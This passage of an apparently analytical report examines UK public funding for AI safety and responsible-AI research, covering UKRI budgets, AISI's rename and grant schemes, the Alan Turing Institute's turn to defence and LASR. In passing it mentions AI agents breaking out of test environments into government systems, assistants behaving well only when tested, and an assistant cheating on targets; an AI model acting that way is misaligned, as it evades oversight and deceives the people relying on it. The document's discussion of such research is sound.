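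The reply is convincing about AISI's budget, but the argument from trust supports some kinds of safety research better than others. A hospital will stop using an AI assistant that makes obvious mistakes, so there is a commercial reason to find those mistakes first, and assurance researchers can expect support. But patients may completely trust an assistant that behaves well only when it is being tested. Research on such problems needs a government that worries about the harm itself, whatever the public thinks of AI.

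By late 2026 events had brought the two justifications closer together. The committee's MPs accepted that Britain would prosper from AI only if people trusted it, and used this to argue for a law because AI agents had broken out of test environments and got into government systems. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that in October the Treasury similarly justified extra money for AISI, and £100 million for a new AI biosecurity laboratory, by saying that AI's economic benefits depended on resilience to cyber and biological threats.

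## Where has UKRI put its AI money since the action plan?

Although Clifford's plan did not ask for a general increase in AI research grants, UKRI gave AI more money than any other industrial sector in the four-year budget it published in December 2025, slightly ahead of life sciences. In February 2026 UKRI published its first AI strategy and announced "a record £1.6 billion" for AI up to 2030, which was already in the December budget.

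### £1.6 billion, mostly later

UKRI divides the £1.6 billion between government priorities, which the research councils mostly handle, and support for companies. The table also shows EPSRC's budget for open grants, for which researchers in any of its subjects propose their own questions.

| £ million | 2026–27 | 2027–28 | 2028–29 | 2029–30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI: government priorities | 143 | 254 | 340 | 397 | 1,133 |
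| AI: support for companies | 101 | 109 | 115 | 127 | 452 |
| EPSRC open grants, all subjects | 292 | 294 | 288 | 295 | 1,170 |

Universities will compete mainly for the £1,133 million. Only £143 million of that, or 9 per cent of the headline figure, falls in 2026–27. Over a third falls in 2029–30, when there may be another government. UKRI describes these budgets as a guide.

Funding for EPSRC's open grants hardly grows, so it will probably shrink after inflation. Funding for an unfashionable idea about AI safety will therefore depend more on whether the idea fits one of UKRI's programmes. In UKRI's budget announcement, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, praised this approach as "doing fewer things better".

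It is unclear how much of the £1.6 billion is new. In February UKRI listed three sums it would deliver under the strategy, all of which ministers had already announced: £137 million for AI in science, £250 million for cloud computing and £36 million for Cambridge's supercomputer. If all three are part of the £1.6 billion, they make up more than a quarter of it, but UKRI did not say whether they are. The total also includes work that UKRI does on DSIT's behalf, and the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* says this part could change. The total can't be compared with UKRI's earlier AI spending either, because UKRI says its new budget lines do not match the old ones.

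### Six priorities without prices

UKRI set six priorities in the strategy: developing AI technology, using AI in research, training people, getting AI adopted, making it responsible and trustworthy, and building data and computing infrastructure. It gave no sum for any of them, so readers can't tell from the strategy how much responsible AI will get.

Charlotte Deane, the head of EPSRC, wrote in the foreword that UKRI had a duty to ensure AI was "deployed safely and effectively". This would mean taking account of "issues such as alignment, environmental impact, malicious use, and appropriate regulation". Alignment in this sense does not come up again, and UKRI uses "frontier" only for the companies it hopes to attract to Britain.

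Under its responsible AI priority, UKRI wants regulated sectors to be using AI systems by 2031 that have passed checks on safety, fairness and accountability. It promised to support technical research on assurance, safety, explainability and reducing bias, and research on the social side of using AI well. It may also require the AI projects it funds to use responsible AI tools and training. Research on whether a hospital's AI assistant treats patients fairly would fit this priority.

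Alignment researchers might do better under technology development, where UKRI wants Britain to lead in explainable AI and in "human-in-the-loop" systems, which keep a person involved in decisions. Both are clearly relevant to human oversight. But UKRI presented them, along with AI agents and AI that runs on small devices, as fields in which Britain could win, and applicants would probably have to make the same case.

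UKRI's plans for the first year are modest. Its 2026–27 delivery plan promised responsible AI training for small and medium-sized businesses through BRAID, the arts and humanities programme, and studies and international partnerships to help shape standards for "safer, greener AI". It did not say how much these would cost. BRAID also has fellows working inside DSIT, Ofcom and other public bodies on subjects including AI regulation and safety.

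UKRI was more specific about using AI in other subjects. It wants at least 90 per cent of the doctoral students it funds to have access to relevant AI training. In autumn 2026 it invited proposals from teams combining AI specialists with scientists and engineers, under the title "Enabling AI adoption across science and engineering". The 20 Turing AI Fellows it named that October work mostly on using AI in other fields.

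### How one lab became two

The first major investment under the strategy was a laboratory for fundamental AI research. Ministers announced it on 4 March 2026, with up to £40 million over six years, and presented it largely as a way to make AI reliable. The UK government's *Government to create new lab to keep UK in the fast lane* listed "hallucinations, unreliable memory and unpredictable reasoning" as problems the lab might solve. (A model hallucinates when it states something false as though it were fact.) The announcement said future systems could be "far more accurate, transparent and trustworthy".

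The minister promoted the lab by emphasising reliability, but applicants did not have to work on it to get funding. In UKRI's call for proposals, *Fundamental AI Research Lab*, EPSRC wrote that it was "not specifying research priorities" beyond novel work on fundamental AI. It also told applicants to avoid duplicating AI companies' main areas of work. A team that simply proposed to make existing models more accurate might have done badly, since every large AI company is trying to reduce hallucinations.

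The timetable was tight, with registration closing on 16 March and the grant meant to start on 1 May. Raia Hadsell, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, chaired the review panel. EPSRC had planned a single award, but on 23 June UKRI announced two labs, led by University College London (UCL) and Oxford, which would share up to £60 million.

UKRI said this went "further than first planned", which is true of the total. But if the labs share the money equally, each will get up to £30 million, a quarter less than the single lab would have received. So far, they have been promised much less than that. Under the original terms, the winner's first research grant would last 18 months and cover work costing up to £7.5 million. EPSRC would pay £6 million of this and the universities would pay the rest. A further £1.9 million would train at least ten doctoral students over six years. Together,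 the £6 million and £1.9 million come to nearly £8 million, which matches what UKRI said each lab would get initially.

The other £44 million or so depends on an assessment that UKRI scheduled for autumn 2026, with a result promised in the call by the start of February 2027. Until then, the "£60 million" labs have only £16 million secured, though their prospects of receiving the rest are good.

The call also guaranteed the winner 2 million processor-hours a year on the AI Research Resource, enough to run about 230 processors continuously. The government can reschedule that time if it needs the machines for something more urgent.

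### Did reliability survive?

The main task of UCL's Science of Fundamental AI Research (SOFAIR) Lab is to develop open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware. But the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers join landmark UK Initiative to build next-generation open-source AI* describes the lab as a response to weaknesses in "robust reasoning, uncertainty awareness, and explainability". Uncertainty awareness means that a model can detect when its answer is a guess, which would address hallucination quite directly. When UKRI announced the award, David Barber, who leads the lab, complained that many AI systems still gave "inaccurate responses to questions". Yarin Gal, formerly the taskforce's research director, is one of the academics involved.

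Oxford's British Open-ended Learning and Discovery (BOLD) Lab has a looser connection. Its director, Jakob Foerster, wants AI that can learn without huge central data centres and is "better aligned with human needs". The lab will work on new learning algorithms, human-centred AI and robots. At its launch in September, the University of Oxford's Jim Naismith said the lab's ambition was "to put the human in the loop". Its work could produce systems that are easier to supervise, or just more pleasant to work with. Neither lab's published aims mention unreliable memory, the other fault ministers singled out in March.

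Whether any of this work counts as safety research depends on the effects of making a model more reliable. For example, a doctor can oversee an AI assistant much more easily if it flags uncertain answers. SOFAIR is also building an open-source foundation model to test its ideas, which could let academics elsewhere study how a large model develops during training, something companies rarely allow.

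Every customer wants accuracy, but an accurate model can still pursue the wrong goal. A lab cannot take back a powerful model once it has released it openly, and other people can remove the safeguards. EPSRC did ask for "responsible innovation", with attention to bias, privacy, security and ethics "where appropriate". The leads it suggested for the management team covered technology, finance, monitoring and equality, but not safety.

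SOFAIR's work on uncertainty counts as safety research under a broad definition, and some of BOLD's work may too, but the full £60 million does not, and UKRI has never said that it does. The labs exist to give Britain its own AI technology and reduce its dependence on a few large companies.

### What the Sovereign AI Fund offers universities

The Sovereign AI Fund is separate from UKRI, but universities can apply for some of its money. It invests £500 million on the government's behalf and made its first investments in April 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *UK AI Sovereign Fund Grant*. The Sovereign AI Fund's *Backing British AI Startups* offers companies £1 million to £10 million each and up to a million processor-hours. A professor who starts a company can take such an investment, but a university department can't.

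Universities can, however, lead bids for grants from the Sovereign AI Fund. The first round of its *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme* had £9 million, in grants of £1 million to £9 million. Applications opened on 16 April and closed on 5 June. Subject to approval, the fund planned a larger programme later in 2026, worth up to £160 million over four years.

The grants pay only for valuable AI data sets and automated laboratories. One of the fund's focus areas is "AI Trust Integrity and Assurance", so a safety group could have applied to build, for example, a large public collection of cases in which AI agents disobeyed their instructions. If the group gave everyone fair access and did not sell the results, the fund could pay the full eligible cost instead of UKRI's usual 80 per cent. Commercial projects normally get half.

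But the fund does not cover running costs once the asset is working, or any activity that does not contribute directly to creating it. The group could use it to collect the cases but would need another grant to find out why the agents disobeyed. The £1 million minimum is also five times the largest award from AISI's Challenge Fund. These rules are sensible for a programme meant to supply British startups with things they need, but they make it a poor source of ordinary research funding.

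### Has spending on responsible AI gone up or down?

There is no reliable figure for UKRI's annual spending on responsible or trustworthy AI before and after January 2025. It can't be calculated from UKRI's budgets because they have no line for this spending and UKRI has changed how it budgets twice since the action plan.

In April 2025, UKRI stopped "over-profiling", which means planning to spend more than its budget because some projects always run late. UKRI (2025) warned that, as a result, its budgets for 2022–23 to 2024–25 "do not lend themselves to direct comparison" with 2025–26. It then reorganised its budgets for 2026–27. The Campaign for Science and Engineering (2025), which lobbies for research, welcomed the four years of figures but asked for "more effort to enable past comparison".

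UKRI's announced funding under responsible AI labels has fallen a long way, though announcements alone don't show where its money has gone. Between June 2023 and February 2024, UKRI announced about £62 million under these labels: £31 million for Responsible AI UK, £21 million for businesses and nearly £10 million for BRAID. This total excludes the £4 million that UKRI added to Responsible AI UK in 2024, and the American partnerships, which were partly for AI in science. UKRI announced nothing on that scale under the same labels in its 2026 strategy or its delivery plan for the year.

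UKRI's annual spending on Responsible AI UK, its largest responsible AI programme, has probably changed little since the action plan. The original schedule set payments of between £4 million and £6 million a year throughout, and the plan appeared during the second year. If UKRI has kept roughly to that schedule, it is following a commitment it made before the plan, so the steady spending is not evidence of UKRI's current interest in the subject.

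UKRI's public grants database, Gateway to Research, could support a better comparison. This would mean searching it for the relevant words, reading each project's description, and spreading each award over the years it covers. A word search alone would be unreliable. The call for the new labs required "responsible innovation", so the count might include both labs and wrongly show a sharp rise in responsible AI funding. It might also include Responsible AI UK's money twice, once as the main grant and again as the projects it funds.

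The closest published work is *Shaping responsible innovation through AI* (Chen, Acur and colleagues, 2026), which examined 3,287 AI-related social science projects funded by UKRI. It found that concerns such as privacy, transparency and fairness were becoming more visible but that projects dealt with them unevenly. This is useful evidence about how researchers use AI, but it covers the projects' topics rather than their cost, and it leaves out the computer science departments where most technical safety research happens.

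UKRI is probably still making steady payments on old awards and few large new awards. If so, spending will drop when the old awards end.

### What follows Responsible AI UK?

UKRI has not named a successor to Responsible AI UK in the strategy or in the AI plans in its 2026–27 delivery plan. Unless UKRI acts, its two main responsible AI programmes will both end in 2027–28, when Responsible AI UK's grant and BRAID's extension run out.

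The closest thing to a replacement is the strategy's promise to bring researchers, regulators and organisations that use AI together in "single funding programmes". This may be Responsible AI UK under another name, but its stated purpose is narrower, which is to get "validated, trustworthy systems" into wider use in regulated sectors. Liakata's tests for medical and legal language models would easily fit that purpose, but a project that concluded police forces should not buy a system at all might be harder to fit.

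Responsible AI UK started about five months after its open call, so UKRI could still avoid a gap with a new call in autumn 2027, although researchers on short contracts will have started looking for other jobs by then. UKRI should be able to afford another programme. Its AI budget for government priorities reaches £340 million in 2028–29, and a programme at £5 million a year would use about 1.5 per cent of that.

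## Did renaming the AI Safety Institute change what academics could be funded to study?

Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (still AISI) in a single speech, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, whereas UKRI can take years to change what it funds. He also gave the institute a new team to study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office and said it would work with the Ministry of Defence's scientists, but he did not mention its grants.

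When it was renamed, AISI already had one grant competition in progress, with rules written under the old name, and it opened another nineteen days later. Its requirements for the two competitions are a better guide to the effect on academics than anything Kyle said in Munich. But the competitions had different purposes, so the renaming can't account for every difference between them.

### "Won't change" and "will not focus"

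Kyle said in the UK government's press release on the new name, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute's work "won't change". His department added in the same release that AISI "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Both claims can be true only if the institute had not been focusing on those subjects before.

Kyle kept rewording the second claim. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said AISI's scientists were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". Ten days later, in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) returned to the phrase "will not focus on". In a written statement to Parliament the same day, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said the team's work "doesn't centre on" these matters and that the new name better reflected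 "the priorities they have always focussed on".

An institute can pay for a study of bias without making bias its main focus or deciding what counts as bias. A university team could measure how much worse a hospital's AI assistant treats patients who speak little English, and leave ministers or judges to decide whether the gap amounts to discrimination. Kyle argued that AISI's staff were "not politicians", which is a good reason for them not to make that decision but doesn't justify stopping anyone from measuring the gap.

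Kyle was much clearer about loss of control. He told the Munich audience that AISI's scientists wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control", and that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". His speech showed that Meyer (2025) was wrong to report for Fortune, in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, that AISI no longer seemed to be focusing on the danger of AI running amok. Meyer's was a fair guess from the press release, in which the department mentioned weapons, cyberattacks and crime but not loss of control.

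Kyle told Onwurah that the change brought the government "into line with public expectations" of such an institute. Meyer suspected that Britain was aligning itself with Donald Trump's administration, which disliked talk of both AI safety and inclusion. The timing fits, since Britain had joined the United States that week in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration. But Kyle never gave that as a reason, and the new name also suited the growth plan the government had just published.

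### The objections

In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the government had "explicitly cut out" bias from AISI's work. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that ignoring the problem could turn the public against the technology. Ministers had been using the same argument about public trust to justify safety research since 2023. In a longer version of his comments, in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, he also asked who would study AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment.

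Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". The AI Now Institute, an American research group, was more worried about AISI's turn towards defence. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) warned that frontier models could themselves threaten national security.

Ian Hogarth, still AISI's chair, had defended the new name in the press release announcing it, before Birtwistle and other critics had spoken. "The Institute's focus from the start has been on security," he said. Meyer asked the government who would monitor bias and had received no answer by the time the article appeared. Kyle addressed the question in his letter to Onwurah, saying his department was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI, and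 through its work on assurance.

### Was security the focus from the start?

There is good evidence for Hogarth's claim. He had told the Lords in September 2023 that national security risks came first. AISI's first test results, published in May 2024, covered models' cyber, chemical and biological abilities, their ability to act as agents, and how well their safeguards worked. The AI Security Institute's online blog posts go back to February 2024, and no title or summary up to late October 2026 mentions bias, before or after the rename.

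AISI's early plans were broader than that. When the UK government launched the institute in November 2023, it said AISI would explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. In a January summary of the institute's founding plans, the trade body techUK (2024) listed analysing models' training data for bias as a possible technique. A month later, techUK (2024) listed "societal impacts" as one of AISI's four areas for testing models before release, alongside misuse, autonomous systems and safeguards.

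AISI planned work on bias and also did some. In February 2024 it published summaries of two case studies from its research, covering misuse and bias, according to We Count's *AI Safety Institute Approach to Evaluations*. That month it hired Summerfield to lead what Hogarth called "our societal impacts work". On its first anniversary, in November 2024, AISI still described its research as partly about how AI's harms would "impact our society".

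So security was always the main focus, and Hogarth was wrong only if he meant it was the only one. Bias seems to have been a small part of the institute's own research, so "won't change" is more accurate than it first sounds. The institute has also continued to study some social effects of AI since the rename. In September 2025 it published a study of whether chatbots misinform voters, and in December it published another in *Science* on AI's ability to persuade people. In February 2026 it released a pilot study on AI and workers' productivity, done with the government's Future of Work Unit, which at least partly answered Birtwistle's question about jobs.

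Academics depended more on the work AISI would fund elsewhere than on its own research, and the social side had been much larger in that externally funded work.

### What AISI asked for in October 2024

When Michelle Donelan announced the systemic AI safety grants in May 2024, the department said they would "broaden the Institute's remit" to cover AI's effects on society, according to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024) explains that AISI had until then concentrated on how models could be misused or cause accidental harm, but that the danger also depended on the systems around them. This supports Hogarth's account of the first six months. By the time of the rename, the institute had therefore been deliberately looking beyond security for nine months.

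The competition opened on 15 October 2024 and did not cover alignment research aimed at changing how a model behaves. The AI Safety Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* (2024) uses misinformation to illustrate this limit. Applicants could propose ways to help people recognise trustworthy content online, when AI's output is often unreliable, but not ways to train a model to be more factual.

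AISI suggested fifteen areas of research. Five applied across the economy:

- tools for monitoring AI's risks to society;
- markets, including insurance, that would put a price on those risks;
- infrastructure for AI agents, such as ways to identify them and log what they do;
- governance tools, for example automatic "circuit breakers";
- studies of where people rely on AI too much or too little.

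The other ten were sectors, including education, finance, law, transport, and food, water and energy. AISI raised bias in two of them, noting that AI could reinforce "societal biases" in the emergency services and asking whether biases in transport systems might affect people's access to services. It also wanted AI tools that would spot dangerous orders for synthetic DNA or help defend networks from attack. The list was not meant to be complete, but AISI preferred risks that might appear within two to five years to those from much more advanced AI.

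Almost any British organisation could apply. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), a guide for applicants, required a project's leader to work for a UK organisation that UKRI could fund, or for a business or other non-academic body that could receive government subsidies. Researchers abroad could help run a project but not lead it, and they could receive at most 30 per cent of its cost, or £60,000 on the largest grant of £200,000.

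Reviewers looked for proposals that were "innovative, relevant, feasible, and actionable". People from outside AISI and UKRI screened the applications first, and the organisers warned that they might shortlist partly at random if too many applied. An expert panel then ranked the shortlisted proposals, and AISI made the final choice. Winners kept the rights to their work but had to publish what they learned and release any software as open source.

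Kyle had been technology secretary for three months when the competition opened, and he justified it by its effect on growth. "My focus is on speeding up the adoption of AI across the country," he said in the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, adding that public trust was central to this. He was therefore making an economic case for safety research before both the action plan and the rename.

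### Who won

AISI received more than 300 applications. Over 150 reviewers cut them to 82, and 20 won funding, about one in 15 of all applications. The AI Security Institute named the winners in *Strengthening AI resilience* on 3 April 2025, seven weeks after the rename. Seventeen of the 20 teams included a university.

Several of the projects had little to do with bioweapons or cyberattacks. Gina Neff at Queen Mary University of London won a grant to study how workplaces could help counter AI's risks. Mark McGill at Glasgow, with colleagues there and at Edinburgh, would study what AI in smart glasses and other wearables might reveal about people. A team led from Southampton would study AI models that can work out where a photograph was taken, and the Alan Turing Institute would investigate how AI-made disinformation could lead to public disorder after a security incident.

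No project had the word "bias" in its title, although some may have covered the subject. At least one was closer to alignment than AISI's rules had suggested projects would be. Nick Hawes and Ruth Chang at Oxford proposed to study how AI should handle hard choices, and AISI listed work on decision theory that would help AI systems make "safer and more aligned choices".

AISI may have chosen the grants on this list before it was renamed. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic Safety Grants* (2024) scheduled the final decisions for mid-January 2025, a month before Kyle's speech. If AISI kept to that timetable, the list shows that the renamed institute honoured its earlier decisions, but not whether the rename affected later ones.

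### What AISI asked for in March 2025

The Challenge Fund opened on 5 March 2025 with £5 million for grants of £50,000 to £200,000, enough for between 25 and 100 projects. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund* lists the fund's four priorities as safeguards against misuse, control (procedures that keep an AI system in check even if it tries to misbehave), alignment, and the resilience of infrastructure.

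The minister for AI, Feryal Clark, gave much the same reason for the money as Kyle had in October. In the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, she said the research would help by "protecting critical infrastructure and removing barriers to adoption". Her department now put national security first, but mentioned trust and growth in the same sentence. Three weeks after the rename, Hogarth still used the word "safety", calling alignment and human oversight two of the main open questions in "technical AI safety".

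The rules on who could apply had changed more than the reasons for the funding. The AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* (2025) invited applications from academics and non-profits in Britain and abroad. A university in Toronto, for example, could now lead a project and keep the whole grant, whereas in the earlier competition it could have received at most 30 per cent. British academics now competed with foreign universities instead of companies.

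Assessors considered a project's likely impact and whether it would go ahead without AISI's money. Applicants who passed the first stage worked on their full proposal with an AISI researcher, known as a research sponsor. AISI's published rules do not mention outside reviewers. Working with a sponsor must improve many proposals and is much quicker than peer review, but it also favours research that somebody at AISI already finds interesting.

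AISI revised the fund after three months, when it had received over a hundred applications. It had planned to pay winners only when they finished, which would have been hard on small organisations, and it changed to monthly payments. According to the AI Security Institute's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*, it also brought the fund's priorities closer to its new research agenda. The government had described that agenda as "tackling the hardest technical challenges in AI security" (quoted in techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda*, 2025). The closing date was 1 August 2025, according to a government notice on Contracts Finder (2025).

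### Which topics did AISI name?

The table compares the topics that AISI and ministers named when inviting applications to each competition. "Not mentioned" means that neither named the topic, not that AISI would have refused an application on it.

| Topic | Systemic grants, October 2024 | Challenge Fund, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Named, in emergency services and transport | Not mentioned |
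| Misinformation | Named, as a main example | Not mentioned |
| Misuse for weapons or cyberattack | Biosecurity and cyberattacks named, mostly from the defender's side | Misuse and cyberattacks named; weapons not mentioned |
| Criminal misuse | Partly named: insider trading and market manipulation | Not mentioned separately from other misuse |
| Resilience of infrastructure | Named; the purpose of the scheme | Named as a priority |
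| Human oversight | Partly named: monitoring AI agents | Named as a priority |
| Alignment | Not mentioned; work on models themselves ruled out | Named as a priority |

The only kind of research AISI expressly ruled out in either competition was work on the models themselves, and it did so before the rename. The biggest change in the rules therefore favoured alignment researchers. For example, a proposal to test whether a hospital's AI assistant had learned to cheat on its waiting-time targets would have struggled to fit the 2024 competition, but AISI was asking for that kind of work in 2025.

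Bias and misinformation disappeared from the list, but academics who study them could still apply, because AISI also welcomed "other innovative and impactful topics" in the safe and secure development of AI. Few would have thought it worth the effort, since even a short application takes days to write and the minister responsible had just told Parliament that bias was outside AISI's remit. AISI has not published its rejected applications, so nobody outside it can tell whether bias researchers applied and were rejected or went elsewhere.

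The table's results for criminal misuse are surprising. Kyle had made the subject central to the rename, with its own team, but neither his department nor AISI singled it out when they launched the fund three weeks later. AISI seems to have intended its own staff to do most of the work on the subject, and they published research on fraud and AI-generated images of child abuse over the following year.

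The rename probably explains little of this. AISI could hardly have designed the Challenge Fund in nineteen days, so most of its priorities must predate the new name, unless officials planned the fund and the rename together. The systemic grants were also meant for research on society from the beginning, while the Challenge Fund was meant to help with AISI's technical problems and might have left out bias under either name. The fairest test would be whether AISI still listed the social topics in a second round of the systemic grants, held after the rename.

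### The second round

AISI had led people to expect a second phase with larger grants. In May 2024 it said it would later invite "more substantial proposals". The notice for the October competition, reproduced in AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, promised "future rounds with more substantial awards". AISI also told applicants it would judge the first phase partly by whether that phase identified promising directions for larger grants in the second. The first phase was worth £4 million of the £8.5 million Donelan had announced, leaving £4.5 million.

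There is no sign that a second round opened. By mid-2025 AISI stated on its grants page that applications had closed and the 20 projects were under way, and it no longer mentioned further phases. AISI had announced the first competition on its blog but had not announced another there by 26 October 2026. Clifford had recommended in the action plan that these grants be expanded, but ministers did not mention this in their progress update a year later.

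AISI may have moved the remaining £4.5 million into the Challenge Fund. The sums are close, and resilience was one of the fund's four priorities. But neither AISI nor the department has said so, and the money may equally have been lost to a budget cut or spent on the institute's own staff. AISI's next large fund, launched in July 2025, was for alignment. By August 2026 it expected to run "further academic grant programs", according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, but it did not say on which subjects.

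The programme's lapse probably hurt social researchers more than the new name did. The first grants were for twelve months of exploratory work, so most of the teams would have finished by about spring 2026. Even if Neff's team had found a good way to involve workers in AI safety, it could not have applied for a larger grant from AISI, which had funded the pilot. AISI has not said why it let the programme lapse. Kyle's wish for a narrower institute, a shortage of staff or disappointment with the results could each explain it.

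### Could bias researchers still turn to UKRI?

Academics could turn to UKRI, though Kyle did not mention it when he told Onwurah and Parliament about the Fairness Innovation Challenge and his department's work on assurance. He gave no budget for either scheme and did not say whether academics could still apply to the challenge. Birtwistle had said it was "unclear if there's still a plan" to deal with bias, and Kyle offered little evidence of one beyond these two examples of existing work.

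The rename did not change UKRI's rules. EPSRC still accepted proposals on any subject within its field, so a computer scientist could apply for funding to study bias in medical AI in March 2025 just as in January. In its AI strategy of February 2026, UKRI explicitly promised to support technical research on reducing bias, among other topics.

Finding a funding competition designed for the subject was harder because UKRI has not named a successor to Responsible AI UK. Someone with a new idea about bias would mostly have to apply for an open EPSRC grant, competing with researchers from every other subject the council covers.

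An open grant has an advantage over AISI's schemes for this kind of work because it can be much larger than £200,000 and last for several years. That suits a team that wants to follow a hospital's AI assistant from purchase to everyday use. But UKRI cannot offer a research sponsor who tests the newest models before companies release them, so academics who want to know whether those models are biased will usually have to wait for their public release.

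## How did the security priority reach the Alan Turing Institute and university security labs?

Peter Kyle could rename the AI Security Institute in a speech because it was part of his own department. The Alan Turing Institute is a charity with its own trustees, and redirecting it took a ministerial letter, pressure over funding and more than a year of upheaval. A smaller partnership had already brought national security money to Oxford and Queen's University Belfast by the time Kyle wrote that letter.

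### What the institute was for

EPSRC and five universities set up the Alan Turing Institute in 2015 as a national centre for data science, and it later took on AI as well. By 2024 it had the backing of more than a dozen universities, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024). Many of its researchers have kept their university jobs and worked at the institute part-time. (The Turing AI Fellowships are separate, and UKRI funds those.)

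UKRI funds the institute through EPSRC. The current agreement provides £100 million over five years from 2024, and charities and companies also pay for some projects. This money goes to the institute, so a university gets a share only if the institute chooses to work with its academics.

The Alan Turing Institute (2023) promised "technology for public good" in its strategy. Its work on AI ethics and policy was mostly practical help for public bodies. In 2019 David Leslie, one of its ethicists, wrote a guide to AI ethics and safety for the public sector, and in 2020 the institute and the Information Commissioner's Office published guidance on explaining AI decisions to the people affected. A hospital buying an AI assistant to rank patients could have used both documents to decide what to ask the seller and what to tell the patients. This work was responsible AI as the research councils used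 the term, and it had little to do with the dangers of frontier models.

The institute was already doing defence research. EPSRC (2024) published an independent review of its first five years, in which the reviewers endorsed defence and national security as one of three areas to concentrate on, alongside the environment and healthcare (Research Live, 2024). They found clear value in the institute's work and recommended five more years of funding. But they thought its governance was holding it back, and told it to support research that added to university work rather than duplicating it.

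### Kyle's letter

Technology secretary Peter Kyle wrote to the Alan Turing Institute's chair, Douglas Gurr, in July 2025. Villegas (2025), in *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence*, reports that Kyle wanted the institute to "prioritise defence, national security and sovereign capabilities" under leaders who reflected that focus. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* quotes him as writing that "current non-defence activity would need to be reoriented" to support the new focus.

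The BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* reported that Kyle's letter also made further government investment depend on "delivery of the vision". Staff alleged that he had threatened to withdraw the institute's funding. The quoted words are milder than that, but the institute gets most of its money from the government, so it would not have needed a blunter warning.

Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025) reported that Innes, the chief executive, and Gurr agreed on 15 August to "step up" the defence work. They said they would continue research on the environment and healthcare where it could support "the government’s missions and the interests of our philanthropic and private funders".

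### Seventy-eight projects and a new chief executive

The institute had problems before the letter arrived. It had begun reorganising, and two long-standing professors and a recently appointed chief technology officer left in the months before August. That month, staff complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. Holyrood, a Scottish politics magazine, reported that they accused the leadership of misusing public funds, creating a toxic workplace and failing to deliver the charity's mission.

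Innes announced her resignation in September, saying it was "the right time for new leadership". Kyle left the department in that month's reshuffle, but the policy continued. Patrick Vallance, the science minister, told the Lords on 18 September that the institute still had to move from "a broad portfolio of projects toward a more focused model", according to Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025).

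By October the institute had closed, completed or spun out 78 projects that did not fit its new direction. Some of these may not have been cuts, since a completed project may have ended on time and a spun-out one may continue elsewhere. Kyle was not responsible for every closure either, since UnHerd (2025) reported that staff were already losing projects and facing redundancy because the institute was short of money. His letter probably influenced which projects survived more than it caused the cuts.

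The institute's new mission was to develop tools to protect energy, transport and utilities from cyberattacks. It also planned to work more closely with the defence and intelligence agencies, and commissioned Blythe Crawford, a former air commodore, to advise on what more it could do for them.

UKRI was still dissatisfied with the institute in April 2026. Its *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* reported that an independent panel had found "clear evidence of scientific excellence" but judged value for money and strategic alignment "not yet satisfactory". The panel wanted a single mission with "national resilience, security and defence at its core" and the return of outside scientific advice. UKRI gave the institute until September to produce a plan, which independent assessors would then examine.

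The Alan Turing Institute's new chief executive, George Williamson, came from the government unit that builds devices for the intelligence agencies. In October he said that the institute would focus mainly on national resilience, which covers protecting critical systems and detecting state-backed disinformation (Stan, 2026, *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*). He also wanted the institute to build small, nationally owned models, because in June the United States had temporarily blocked foreign access to Anthropic's best models.

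Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026) reported on 30 November that reviewers had found "positive progress". The institute had therefore survived calls to close it, with a narrower purpose and a chief executive from the security sector.

### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

Pat McFadden, a Cabinet Office minister, launched the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) at a NATO cyber defence conference on 25 November 2024. The launch came seven weeks before the action plan and nearly twelve weeks before AISI changed its name, so ministers were already funding university research as "AI security" while AISI was still called the AI Safety Institute.

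LASR is a partnership rather than a single laboratory. Government Technology's *New Laboratory for AI Security Research* lists GCHQ, the National Cyber Security Centre, the defence ministry's science laboratory, AISI, the Turing, Oxford and Queen's Belfast among its members. Plexal, an innovation company, handles relations with industry.

The government gave LASR an initial £8.22 million and hoped companies would add to it. LASR (2024) says the money came from the Integrated Security Fund, a cross-government budget for national security, so LASR did not have to compete with physics or medicine for UKRI funding. The sum is close to the £8.5 million announced for AISI's systemic safety grants six months earlier. At the launch, the partners did not say how they would divide LASR's funding.

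Oxford's part began with ten doctoral students in the departments of computer science, engineering, mathematics, physics and statistics. They study the security of AI and machine learning, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership*. Oxford's cyber security centre studies AI supply chains, meaning the ready-made models, data and software that most AI products depend on. If forty hospitals buy assistants from different companies that all adapted the same free model, one tampered file in that model could affect every hospital.

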